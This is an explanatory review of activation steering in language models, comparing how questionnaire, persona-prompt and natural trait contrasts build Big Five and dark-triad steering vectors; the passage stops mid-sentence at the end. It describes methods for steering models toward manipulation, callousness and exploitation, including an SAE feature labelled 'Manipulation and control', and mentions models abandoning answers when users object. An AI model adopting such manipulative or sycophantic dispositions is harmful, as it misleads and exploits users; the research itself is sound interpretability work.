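# Steering language models toward Big Five and dark-triad traits: questionnaire, persona-prompt and natural contrasts compared

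## Personality traits, questionnaires and steering vectors

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing its instructions. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state, which can make its text, for example, chattier, colder or more anxious. They find the vector by comparing examples high in a trait with examples low in it. Much of this work takes its traits from personality psychology, which supplies definitions, ready-made questionnaires and very large samples of human answers.

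### The traits and their inventories

The Big Five, or OCEAN after its initials, is a set of five broad personality dimensions. Psychologists arrived at them through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together the statements people tend to answer alike. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gloss them with adjectives from the psychological literature:

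- Openness: curious, imaginative, artistic, with wide interests.
- Conscientiousness: organised, reliable, thorough.
- Extraversion: outgoing, talkative, assertive, energetic.
- Agreeableness: kind, forgiving, generous, sympathetic.
- Neuroticism: anxious, tense, touchy, unstable.

Everyone falls somewhere on the scale for each of the Big Five traits. The labels vary, and many questionnaires report "emotional stability", which is the reverse of neuroticism, so a rise in emotional stability in one paper can be the same finding as a fall in neuroticism in another.

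The dark triad covers three antisocial traits that the Big Five does not single out, all with callousness at their core. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) describe Machiavellianism as strategic exploitation and manipulation, narcissism as grandiosity and entitlement, and psychopathy as a lack of feeling for others combined with impulsive antisocial behaviour.

Psychologists measure traits with inventories, which are standardised questionnaires with fixed answer choices. Each statement in an inventory is called an item. Many items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-50, was among the first that researchers gave to language models. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave it to BERT and GPT-2. They added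 a blank to each statement ("I am ___ the life of the party") and checked which word, from "never" to "always", the model assigned the highest probability.

Longer questionnaires measure finer distinctions in personality. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut a 300-item questionnaire to 120 items, four for each of 30 narrower facets such as anxiety or assertiveness. Jiang and colleagues then turned similar items into multiple-choice questions for language models. In their Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), each statement is in the second person, and the model chooses how accurately it describes "you".

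| Inventory | Traits | Items |
|---|---|---|
| IPIP-50 | Big Five | 50, ten per trait |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | Big Five | 120, four for each of 30 facets |
| MPI-120 | Big Five | The machine version of the IPIP-NEO-120 |
| Big Five Inventory (BFI) | Big Five | 44 |
| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | Dark triad | 27, nine per trait |

### Scoring two items by hand

The Extraversion items in the IPIP-50 include "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". Respondents rate each item on a five-point scale from Very Inaccurate to Very Accurate.

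The first item is positively keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a high level of the trait, so IPIP's scoring rule gives 1 for Very Inaccurate and 5 for Very Accurate. The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level, so its score is 6 minus the raw answer. If a model answers Moderately Accurate to the first and Very Inaccurate to the second, it scores 4 on the first and 6 − 1 = 5 on the second. The total is 9, or 4.5 per item, which is strongly extraverted. The whole scale has ten items, so totals range from 10 to 50. IPIP adds the item scores, while Jiang and colleagues average them, which puts every trait score between 1 and 5.

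A respondent who ticks Very Accurate for all fifty items, regardless of content, scores 30 on Extraversion, exactly the midpoint, because five items are keyed each way. The same answers give 34 on Agreeableness and on Conscientiousness, 38 on the openness scale (IPIP calls it Intellect/Imagination), and only 18 on Emotional Stability, where eight of the ten items are reverse-keyed. The resulting profile suggests high openness and low emotional stability, but it reflects nothing about the respondent's temperament. A steering vector that only made a model more inclined to agree would therefore move several trait scores at once.

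Longer inventories do not remove the problem. Johnson decided against balancing positively and negatively keyed items in the IPIP-NEO-120 because he gave priority to the reliability of each short scale. All four of its Anxiety items are positively keyed, so a habit of agreeing raises the Anxiety score.

Jiang and colleagues guard against this by measuring both the average and the spread of a model's item scores within each trait. BART, an early language model, averaged 3.00 on openness with a standard deviation of 2.00. On a five-point scale, this requires half the scores to be 5 and half to be 1, which is consistent with a model that gave the same extreme answer to every statement. For humans, the average score on the same trait is 3.44 and the average standard deviation is 1.06.

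### From activations to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, typically thousands, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute a result, then adds that result back to the list. The model's internal numbers are called activations, and the running list is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of the residual stream as a channel through which information passes between the model's parts. It is a convenient place to intervene because whatever a researcher adds at one layer reaches all the later ones.

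To build a vector, researchers run the model on text high in a trait and on text low in it, and record the residual stream at some layer. Usually they average over the tokens of each response, as in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits. Then they subtract:

v = mean(h_high) − mean(h_low)

Here h is the list of activations for one example, and v is the mean-difference vector. Suppose each list had three numbers instead of thousands. If the high examples averaged (0.9, 2.0, −0.3) and the low ones (0.1, 2.0, 0.5), then v would be (0.8, 0, −0.8). The second number is 0 because it was the same in both averages. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves all the differences between them, including any that have nothing to do with the trait.

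During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations:

h ← h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength of steering. With α = 0.5, an activation of (0.4, 1.1, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 1.1, −0.2). A negative α pushes away from the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same method, using the layer at which steering has the strongest effect. Some groups fit the direction by regression on trait scores instead of subtracting two averages, but they apply it the same way.

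Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, explain why steering works by appealing to the Linear Representation Hypothesis. It holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activation space, so moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more likely to appear in the output. The hypothesis is only approximately true. If it were exact, reversing the sign of the steering coefficient α should produce an equal and opposite effect, but Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that steering a model away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects than steering towards it.

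As an alternative to the mean-difference vector, researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split a model's activations into many interpretable directions called SAE features. They can then steer the model by turning selected features up or down, as Berg and Lulla do with a feature labeled "Manipulation and control".

Steering with too large an α, positive or negative, degrades the model's output. Sun and Zhang varied their coefficient between −5 and 5 on Qwen 2.5-7B. Towards the extremes, the answers became repetitive and grandiose, the stated reasoning stopped matching the final choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. They did most of their analysis within ±3. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got gibberish from Llama 3.3 70B with coefficients beyond ±0.4.

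Those two limits are not comparable, because the effect depends on the product αv, and a vector twice as long needs half the coefficient. Groups also differ in which layers and tokens they add the vector to. Blas and colleagues define v as half the difference between the averages of the high and low examples, so one unit of α moves an activation from the midpoint between those averages to the high average. They raise α until a separate classifier labels the text as no longer fluent.

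Steering that breaks a model can also look like a change in personality. A model that picks among five options at random will average about 3 on every trait. If it started at 4.5 on agreeableness, it will seem to have become much less agreeable when it has only lost the ability to answer the question. Any claim about strong steering therefore needs a check that the model still responds coherently. When Berg and Lulla amplified five SAE features at once, 75% of the items on one of their tests failed, and they settled on three features.

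### Self-report, writing and decisions

A researcher can test a steered model by giving it a personality questionnaire, letting it write freely, or having it make a choice. A steering vector may change the results of one test without changing the others.

Inventory answers are self-reports. The IPIP-50 tells respondents to describe themselves "as you generally are now", so each answer is a claim about the respondent's behaviour rather than an observation of it. Psychologists accept such claims from people because people can draw on years of their own conduct, and because the scores predict outcomes such as educational attainment and relationship satisfaction. Neither reason necessarily holds for a language model, whose training text is full of people describing themselves and very possibly includes the inventories too.

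In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior. They gave questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models and then set them tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model drops its answer to a moral dilemma once the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction predicted from human studies, close to the 50% expected by chance. Instructing the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but barely changed their tendency to give in to the user.

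The 52% figure measures whether models resemble people, so it does not rule out that a model could have steady traits that relate to its behaviour in some unhuman way. The low share of significant associations is harder to explain this way. Some of the larger models did better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction 82% of the time, was clearly above chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. Even so, a changed inventory score alone is not evidence of changed behaviour.

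Open-ended writing is closer to what users see. The model answers an ordinary request or tells a story, and a second language model (an LLM judge) scores how strongly the text shows the trait. Many of the prompts are situational judgment tests (SJTs), which describe a situation and ask what the respondent would do. In an example from Blas and colleagues, the respondent is walking home and comes upon children throwing rocks at a small, tied-up dog. Some SJTs ask for a written reply, and others offer fixed options. TRAIT, a collection of 8,000 SJTs, covers both the Big Five and the dark triad.

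However, a judge rates what the model writes, which can change more than what it chooses. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to repay. Compared with no steering, the strongest steering towards altruism tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the sum offered by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the rating and the sum sometimes moved in opposite directions, and the model wrote more warmly about rebuilding trust while sending less money. Decisions therefore need a separate score based on the option chosen or the amount given.

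Some decisions are better evidence of behaviour than others. A model that abandons its answer because a user objected is displaying the behaviour itself. But if a model reads about a colleague's mistake and rates how likely it would be to report it for personal advantage, it is predicting its own conduct, and in that respect the answer is still self-report. Berg and Lulla's test of exploitation and callousness uses twelve short scenarios of this second kind, with a five-point scale much like an inventory's. It improves on an inventory because the scenarios are specific and new, and the model has to weigh a situation instead of endorsing a description of its character. But the answers have no consequences, so these hypothetical choices fall between self-report and behaviour. The games are somewhat closer to behaviour because their rules attach a payoff to each move, though the dollars are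 imaginary.

The high and low examples behind a vector can come from inventory items and the answers to them (a questionnaire-based contrast), from text a model writes after being told to show or avoid the trait (a persona-instructed contrast), or from text and choices that varied without such instructions (a natural contrast). Because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, a vector built from questionnaire answers might mostly reflect a style of answering questionnaires, and one built from role-play might reflect a style of playing a part. The source of the contrast may therefore determine whether steering changes inventory answers, writing or decisions.

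How researchers find a direction may matter. Berg and Lulla report that SAE features they found by contrasting callous with kind responses changed both self-report and scenario choices, while features found by searching for words like "narcissistic" changed only self-report. This result comes from one model, with five trials per condition.

Other results suggest that the source of the contrast does not fully explain how well a vector steers. Frising and Balcells derived their vectors from the inventory scores of 406 fictional characters. These vectors reliably changed which self-descriptions a model selected but had limited influence on its open-ended writing. Blas and colleagues derived theirs from short first-person statements much like inventory items, and in open-ended writing these vectors beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models. Both contrasts are questionnaire-based,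 but Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt and did not go beyond a fixed strength, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs throughout the reply and increased the strength until fluency broke down. A fair comparison of sources has to use the same token positions and the same rule for setting strength.

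## Three ways to build a trait contrast, and what else each one captures

Questionnaire, persona-prompt and natural contrasts differ in who wrote the text, what else is in the model's context, and which tokens the researchers average over. The vector can reflect any of these differences.

### Starting from inventory items

The most direct questionnaire-based contrast treats the model as a respondent. Blas and colleagues give it the system prompt "You are a person," show it a statement such as "I like to see the best in others," and ask whether the statement describes it, Yes or No. The researchers write the answer themselves (prefilling) rather than letting the model choose, and record the activations at the answer word. They use 500 statements on each side of the trait, average the activations for each side, and subtract one average from the other.

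The recording therefore covers one short word. Activations at "Yes" carry some information about the statement, because a token can draw on the tokens before it, but they also represent the word "Yes" itself. Blas and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the high activations from the low ones, and the classifiers were perfect on held-out examples at every layer of all 14 models. They only had to detect a single word, so they could hardly fail, and Blas and colleagues attribute the result to the meanings of Yes and No.

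The contrast also depends on which answers are paired with which statements, and Blas and colleagues do not specify their pairing. Answering No to "I enjoy upsetting people" is agreeable. If one set paired Yes with agreeable statements and the other paired No with disagreeable ones, both sets would describe an agreeable person. They would differ in the answer word and the wording of the statements, but hardly at all in personality.

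Their second contrast replaces the question with the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and prefills the statement itself as the reply. The researchers average over the whole statement. With no Yes or No to detect, the classifiers were perfect in only 0.60% of cases.

Inventories have too few items to fill sets of 500, so Blas and colleagues generated the statements. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to suppose there is an agreeable person and write one very short first-person statement that this person would identify with or, for the low set, would not identify with. They generated 35,000 texts per condition and kept 500 that were fluent and not near-duplicates. The contrast therefore also captures how one small model writes agreeable people's self-descriptions, and most of the 14 models processed text that another model had generated.

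Frising and Balcells replace the two sets with a scale. Their fictional characters supply both the scores and the text, in five steps:

1. They tell Llama 3.3 70B that it is a given character and have it answer the IPIP-50, with a short explanation for each answer.
2. They combine the item scores into five trait scores for each character.
3. They put the character's explanations into a new system prompt, tell the model to respond consistently with them, and ask ten questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Some questions invite personality, such as one about a difficult decision. Others, such as one about the primary colours, do not.
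4. They record activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the whole prompt, and averaged over the response.
5. They average the activations of all characters with the same trait score and fit a linear regression.

The regression has the form

s = w · a + b

where s is the trait score, a is the averaged activation and b is a constant. The list of weights w becomes the steering vector. Unlike a contrast between two groups, it uses the characters in the middle of the scale as well.

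Averaging over characters removes their individual quirks but not properties that correlate with the trait across the cast. If disagreeable characters are more often villains, gangsters or tycoons, the agreeableness direction can also capture menace or business talk. The model's explanations differ in style as well as content. As Tony Soprano, it drops the final g from "doing", and as the media magnate Logan Roy, it writes like a management consultant.

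The regression also has fewer data points than weights. A ten-item scale has 41 possible totals, from 10 to 50, so each question yields at most 41 averaged points, and all ten yield at most 410. An activation has thousands of numbers, each with its own weight. Many different sets of weights will therefore fit the data perfectly, and the fitting procedure picks one of them.

### The persona-vector pipeline

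Persona-instructed contrasts usually have the model write its own examples. Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automated way of doing this in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply it to the Big Five, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, apply it to seven other traits, including apathy and politeness. The pipeline runs as follows:

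1. A strong language model receives a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide. In each pair, one prompt elicits the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other twenty are for testing.
3. An LLM judge scores every response. Wu and Henriksson keep a response only if it gets at least 50 out of 100 for trait manifestation and at least 50 for coherence.
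4. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each response.
5. They subtract the average for the trait-suppressing prompts from the average for the trait-eliciting prompts.
6. They choose a layer. Wu and Henriksson take one near the middle of the network, while Feng and colleagues look for the most effective one.

Generating one response for each combination of prompt and question gives 100 responses on each side of the contrast before filtering. For apathy, one of Wu and Henriksson's instructions is to "respond with emotional detachment and minimal engagement", and the opposite instructions are to show empathy.

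The judge removes failed performances, such as an answer that ignores the instruction. It may also favour obvious ones, because it can only score what is visible in the text. A response that openly expresses indifference is more likely to be kept than one that is subtly unhelpful.

The instruction can also affect the vector directly, because Feng and colleagues collect activations while the model is generating, with the system prompt still in its context. The activations at each response token can depend on that prompt, so two identically worded responses could have different activations if one was generated under "be outgoing" and the other under "be reserved". Running the finished responses through the model again without the system prompt would remove this direct influence, though the acted style of the text would remain.

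Feng and colleagues build a separate vector for each end of each Big Five trait. Extraversion, for example, has an "outgoing" vector and a "solitary" one. If both contained only extraversion, they would point in exactly opposite directions. In their results, the vectors for opposite ends of a trait point strongly away from each other. But the "nervous" vector also resembles the "careless" one, which Feng and colleagues suspect comes from writing in which anxious people are also inattentive or clumsy. If so, the similarity comes from what the model learned about how traits go together rather than from the instructions.

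Questionnaire items can replace the trait-eliciting questions. Berg and Lulla gave 140 items from four dark-triad questionnaires to Llama 3.3 70B, once under a prompt for a manipulative, entitled persona and once under a prompt for an honest, cooperative one. The model responded to each item in two or three sentences, and Berg and Lulla looked for the SAE features that differed most between the two sets of 140 responses. They had first tried terse answers such as "I strongly agree", but these produced no useful contrast. Perhaps the answer words obscured the trait, or perhaps a few words are too little text for trait-related features to become active.

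To check that their result did not depend on the questionnaires, Berg and Lulla repeated the search with responses to 15 hand-written scenarios. "Manipulation and control" came first again, but only two of the top five features matched.

### Sorting text that already varies

In one version of the natural contrast, a researcher asks a model many ordinary questions, samples several answers to each, and has a judge score them for, say, warmth. The warmest answers form the high set and the coldest form the low set. If the task is a choice between a gamble and a sure payment, the researcher can sort the examples by the option the model chose, without a judge. The averaging and subtraction then proceed as usual.

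Sorting a model's unsteered answers by trait only works if the answers vary, and on some traits chat models' answers barely do. When Feng and colleagues had a judge rate unsteered answers from 0 to 100, the average was 93.5 for dependability and 2.8 for carelessness. Sorting those answers would mostly separate the very dependable from the slightly less dependable. The average for being outgoing was 45.4, which leaves more room for answers to score higher or lower. A model trained to be helpful may almost never give a callous answer unprompted, which makes instructions attractive for building dark-triad contrasts.

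The other version sorts human writing by the author's traits. It could use essays by people who have also filled in a personality inventory. Frising and Balcells describe a similar approach as their ideal, in which people answer the Big Five questionnaire and briefly explain each answer. They used fictional characters instead because surveying hundreds of people takes too many resources.

When people write the texts, the trait scores don't depend on a language model's idea of the trait. But the model only reads these texts, so the direction that represents "this writer is extraverted" may not be the one that makes the model itself write like an extravert. The same doubt applies to the statements of Blas and colleagues wherever the model processes another model's words.

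### The trait and everything else

Whatever the source, the vector is a sum:

v = a t + b₁ c₁ + b₂ c₂ + …

Here t is the direction of the trait, and each c is the direction of an unwanted property. Each direction's coefficient is the difference in the average amount of that property between the high and low sets, so it is zero if both sets contain the property equally. An unwanted property that differs between the sets gets mixed up with the trait and is called a confound.

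Each source brings its own confounds:

- Questionnaire-based contrasts can capture the meaning of the answer word, and with it an agreement bias, which is a readiness to endorse any statement. Contrasts made from self-descriptions avoid the answer word but may capture a habit of talking about oneself in short, sweeping claims.
- Persona-instructed contrasts can capture role-play, the act of performing a character, and compliance with the instruction.
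- Natural contrasts can capture topic, style and author. Warm answers may come mostly from questions about friendship, and may be longer. Extraverted essayists may be younger than introverted ones, or write about different things.

Role-play is the clearest example of a confound that is easy to mistake for the trait, because a model that performs cruelty writes cruel text. The performance may still differ from a disposition that affects the model's choices. Han and colleagues found that an instruction to be agreeable changed self-reports far more than behaviour, which is a reason to distinguish performance from disposition.

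### A toy example with three axes

Suppose an activation had only three numbers that measure, in order, the trait, whether the answer is Yes or No, and how strongly the model is playing a role. The pure trait direction would then be (1, 0, 0).

Take extraversion and the positively keyed item "Am the life of the party". A Yes might sit at (0.5, 2, 0) and a No at (−0.5, −2, 0). Subtracting gives

v₊ = (1, 4, 0)

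These numbers are invented, but a large second entry is plausible for a contrast recorded at the answer word. To see how well v₊ isolates the trait, calculate its cosine with the trait axis, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones:

cos = 1 / √(1² + 4²) = 1 / √17 ≈ 0.24

So v₊ is mainly a "say Yes" vector with some extraversion in it.

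On the reverse-keyed item "Don't talk a lot", the extraverted answer is No, at (0.5, −2, 0), and the introverted answer is Yes, at (−0.5, 2, 0). This contrast gives v₋ = (1, −4, 0), which is just as impure. But the average of the two is

(v₊ + v₋) / 2 = (1, 0, 0)

The answer word has cancelled and the trait remains.

The size of the Yes part depends on how evenly the inventory is keyed. With the evenly keyed Extraversion items of the IPIP-50, it would cancel. With the mostly reverse-keyed Emotional Stability items, it becomes (2 × 4 − 8 × 4) / 10 = −2.4, so the vector is (1, −2.4, 0) and its cosine with the trait direction is 0.38. Steering with this vector pushes the model towards No, which is the emotionally stable answer to eight of the ten items. The model's score would therefore rise even if the trait part of the vector did nothing, and the test cannot distinguish this bias from a change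 in the trait.

Role-play can cancel in the same way. Suppose the model's default is (0, 0, 0), and it moves to (1, 0, 3) when told to be extraverted and to (−1, 0, 3) when told to be introverted. Subtracting the default from the instructed-high average leaves (1, 0, 3), whose cosine with the trait is 0.32. Subtracting instructed-low from instructed-high gives (2, 0, 0), because both sets contain the same amount of acting. This is a good reason for the Chen pipeline to use pairs of opposite prompts. The system prompt "You are a person" in the experiments of Blas and colleagues is also harmless because it accompanies both sets.

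### What the cancelling assumes

The unwanted part has to be equally large on both sides to cancel. If Yes and No differ by only 3 on the reverse-keyed item, perhaps because answering a negated sentence is more complicated, the average becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and the cosine drops from 1 to 0.89. An imbalance in the trait part matters less. If the reverse-keyed contrast contained only 0.4 of the trait, the average would be (0.7, 0, 0), which is shorter but still points in the right direction.

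Opposite personas probably need different amounts of role-play. The unsteered model in Berg and Lulla's experiments already scored the maximum of 5 on a scale of prosocial empathy. Such a model behaves roughly as a prosocial persona would anyway, so it needs more role-play to be manipulative and entitled. In the toy example, if the high persona takes 3 units of role-play and the low persona takes 1, the difference is (2, 0, 2). Its cosine with the trait is 0.71, so the difference still contains a good deal of role-play.

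The calculation also assumes that role-play is one property that the model adds on top of any trait. But playing a villain and playing a saint may involve different internal changes. In that case, there would be no shared role-play direction to remove, and role-play would stay mixed with the trait.

Researchers can only balance confounds they have thought of. For natural contrasts, comparing high and low answers to the same question removes most differences in topic, and matching the answers for length removes that difference too. But a difference in how often the answers use exclamation marks would remain unless someone checked for it.

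Finally, a researcher can remove part of the trait along with the confound. Agreeable people may be more inclined to say yes, in which case some of the agreement bias is part of agreeableness. Averaging cannot settle where to separate the two, because that is partly a question of definition.

### Most questionnaire vectors also involve a persona

The studies are harder to sort by source than the sources' names suggest. In the table, "persona instruction" means any request to be, or write as, a person with particular traits.

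| Study | Stimulus | Author of the text | Persona instruction | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blas and colleagues, Yes/No | Item-like statements with an answer | Llama-3.1-8B; researchers supply the answer | Only when writing the statements | The answer word |
| Blas and colleagues, self-description | The same statements as replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Only when writing the statements | The whole statement |
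| Frising and Balcells | IPIP-50 items, then ten general questions | The steered model | When answering the items and when recording activations | Last prompt token, whole prompt or response |
| Berg and Lulla | 140 dark-triad items | The steered model | Yes | Responses, through SAE features |
| Feng and colleagues | Twenty trait-eliciting questions per vector | The steered model | Yes | Response |
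| Wu and Henriksson | Twenty trait-eliciting questions per trait | The steered model | Yes | Response |

The first four rows all use inventory items or imitations of them, and in all four a model received a persona instruction at some point. Blas and colleagues used the instruction to shape the statements but removed it before recording activations. Frising and Balcells, as well as Berg and Lulla, made the persona part of the procedure that produced the high and low activations. Their vectors can therefore contain role-play, and if they steer well, the inventory items may have contributed little.

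Two vectors from the same character and the same question can still differ depending on the token positions used, shown in the last column. An average over the prompt includes the persona description, so it may reflect how the model represents a person described in its input. An average over the response covers text the model is producing. The last prompt token comes just before the model starts to write.

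### Why successful steering does not isolate the trait

Nobody knows the true trait direction in a real model, so nobody can calculate the cosine from the toy example. Researchers usually judge a vector by whether it changes the model's output as they intended. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this test cannot show which direction represents the trait. They conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that a vector pointing in a different direction can produce the same outputs for every prompt and strength.

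Their argument starts from the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. For gentle steering, the logits change by approximately

αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table that records how much each logit changes when each activation number changes slightly. Suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same output. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. The directions with no effect make up the null space of J.

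This depends on the null space being large. A vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens and an activation has only a few thousand numbers, so J could have no null space, but Venkatesh and Kurapath expect it to have a large one in practice. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that the variation in Llama-3.1-8B was concentrated in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 of them can span at most 200 dimensions, so most of the space would show no variation in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones that leave the logits unchanged.

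Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment tests the idea on behaviour. They built mean-difference vectors for five attributes, including agreeableness, from 50 prompt pairs and used them to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then compared how strongly the outputs showed each attribute with and without a random perpendicular direction added to the vector. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In a separate test on different kinds of prompt, however, the difference for agreeableness rose to about 0.7 on prompts like those used to build the vector. They attribute this increase to a noisy classifier.

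The random directions in the main experiment had length 1, so adding them hardly changed the steering vector if it was much longer. A further test used perpendicular directions as long as the steering vector. Adding these did change the logits, so they were clearly not in the null space. For truthfulness on Qwen, steering shifted the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular direction shifted them by another 118.

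Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the vector with a random one shifted the logits even more. This is expected because replacement removes the original vector as well as adding a new one. If the logits responded equally to all directions, the first shift would be 1/√2, or 0.71, of the shift from replacement. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

They also compared each mean-difference vector with the direction along which the same activations varied most. For sentiment on Llama, the cosine between the two was −0.54, yet the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Such a small difference is informative only if both vectors moved the outputs away from the unsteered model's, because two vectors with little effect would also produce similar outputs.

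The experiments therefore support the theorem less strongly than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. The theorem concerns additions to a steering vector that do not change what the model writes. Such additions do not prevent control, and Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering can work without revealing how a model represents a trait. A more practical version of the problem arises in personality research, where two vectors have similar effects on one test but different effects on another.

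In the toy example, suppose an inventory has only positively keyed items, and each unit of the trait or of Yes raises the score by one point. The impure vector (1, 4, 0) then raises the score by 5. The pure vector (1, 0, 0) with a steering coefficient of 5 does the same, so researchers can't distinguish the two vectors by their scores. If the inventory has only reverse-keyed items, each unit of Yes lowers the score by one point instead. The pure vector still adds 5 points, but the impure one subtracts 3. To find out whether a vector carries a particular confound, researchers need a test on which the confound and the trait would have opposite effects.

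## Experiments that compare contrast sources on the same model

Some models are easier to steer than others, so the clearest evidence about contrast sources comes from studies that try several sources on the same model. Three studies from 2026 do this. One compares two ways of turning Big Five statements into a vector. Another compares personality descriptions with a model's own choices as sources for a risk-taking vector. The third compares description, dialogue and narration for the trait "evil".

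### Yes/No answers and self-descriptions

Blas and colleagues used the same 1,000 statements per trait for both contrasts. The Yes/No vector (MDB) comes from the answer word, and the self-description vector (MDS) comes from the statement itself. A model with a persona instruction wrote all the statements, so the experiment compares two vectors from one source rather than questionnaires with personas.

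Blas and colleagues give the same formula for both vectors, half the difference between the Yes and No averages. For MDS this must be a mistake, because they explain the MDS results by the meaning of whole statements.

They also built four vectors from linear probes, simple classifiers that separate high from low activations with a flat boundary. Each vector is perpendicular to its probe's boundary. The probes differ in how they limit their weights and in whether the boundary has to pass through zero. All four use the Yes/No activations.

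To compare vectors fairly, Blas and colleagues measured steering strength in centroid units. Their vector is half the difference between the high and low averages (the centroids), so α = 1, or one centroid unit, covers half the gap at every layer. With a vector of length 1, α = 10 would cover half the gap at a layer where the centroids are 20 apart, but only 0.5% of it at a layer where they are 2,000 apart. Earlier studies often tried only a few values, such as 0.4 to 1.5, and could have stopped far short of the best setting.

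They then searched for the strongest setting of each vector:

1. They chose a trait, a direction (towards or away from it) and a layer, and added the vector at every token of the reply, or at every second, third or fourth.
2. They raised α one unit at a time. At each step, the model answered the MPI-120 and a set of open-ended SJTs, with replies that began "I would" and stopped after 64 tokens.
3. They ended the sweep when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, when more than 5% of replies fell below 90% of that level, or when the answers to both tests stayed identical for three steps.
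4. They kept the most extreme fluent score across all layers and strengths.

Each test had 560 comparisons, one for each combination of 14 models, five traits, two directions and four spacings. The table shows how often each vector had the strongest effect.

| Vector | Activations from | MPI-120 | SJTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description (MDS) | The statement | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Yes/No (MDB) | The answer word | 28.6% | 1.2% |
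| Four probe vectors | The answer word | 19.1% to 27.7% | 0.5% to 2.1% |

Ties count as wins for every vector involved, and they were common on the inventory, so the six shares add up to 169%. On the SJTs, the results were very one-sided.

Blas and colleagues give two reasons for the success of MDS. The first is that a mean difference points directly at the centroids, while the limit on a probe's weights can distort its direction. The second is that whole statements carry more meaning than "Yes" or "No". The results in the table favour the second, because MDB is also a mean difference and did no better than the probes on the SJTs.

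Their sweep for conscientiousness on Qwen3-1.7B shows how the two tests come apart. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Steering | MPI-120, towards / away | SJTs, towards / away |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 4.0 | about 3.7 |
| Yes/No vector | 4.8 / 2.8 | 4.1 / 2.7 |
| Self-description vector | 4.9 / 2.8 | 5.0 / 1.4 |

The vectors perform equally well on the inventory, but the self-description vector moves the score for written replies much further in both directions.

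The inventory score of 2.8 looks suspicious because all six vectors reached the same minimum. In the IPIP-NEO-120, from which the MPI-120 comes, 11 of the 24 conscientiousness items are positively keyed, so a model that answered "Very Accurate" to everything would score (11 × 5 + 13 × 1) / 24 = 2.83. The apparent loss of conscientiousness could therefore come from the model agreeing with every item, but Blas and colleagues do not report the individual answers needed to check this. Such agreement cannot explain the high score of 4.8, which requires the model to reject most of the reverse-keyed items.

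The best layer and strength also differed between the vectors. The Yes/No vector raised the inventory score most at the first layer with α = 1, and the SJT score most at layer 27 with α = 60. The self-description vector worked best at layers 12 to 17 on both tests, with α between 7 and 9. Even α = 9 moves an activation nine times the distance from the midpoint to an average high example, so centroid units make layers comparable but don't keep the model's activations close to the examples.

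The gap between 89.5% and 1.2% probably overstates the advantage of self-descriptions. A sweep produces too many replies to score with a paid LLM judge, so Blas and colleagues used a small classifier trained on the same statements that supplied the vectors. The classifier receives only the reply and gives extreme scores to text that resembles those statements. A vector that makes the model write in their style will therefore score well even if the reply is not a more conscientious answer to the question. Blas and colleagues acknowledge this bias and use the classifier only for the sweeps, but the comparison of the six vectors comes from those sweeps. MDS leads by a much smaller margin on the inventory, which does not depend on the classifier.

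### The self-description vector against a personality prompt

For the comparison with prompting, Blas and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as an LLM judge, which was given both the question and the reply. The prompting method, Jiang and colleagues' Personality Prompting (P²), puts a paragraph about a person high or low in the trait into the system prompt. The paragraph for low conscientiousness describes someone disorderly and careless who makes reckless decisions.

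The summary score adds the success of steering in both directions and averages over the five traits:

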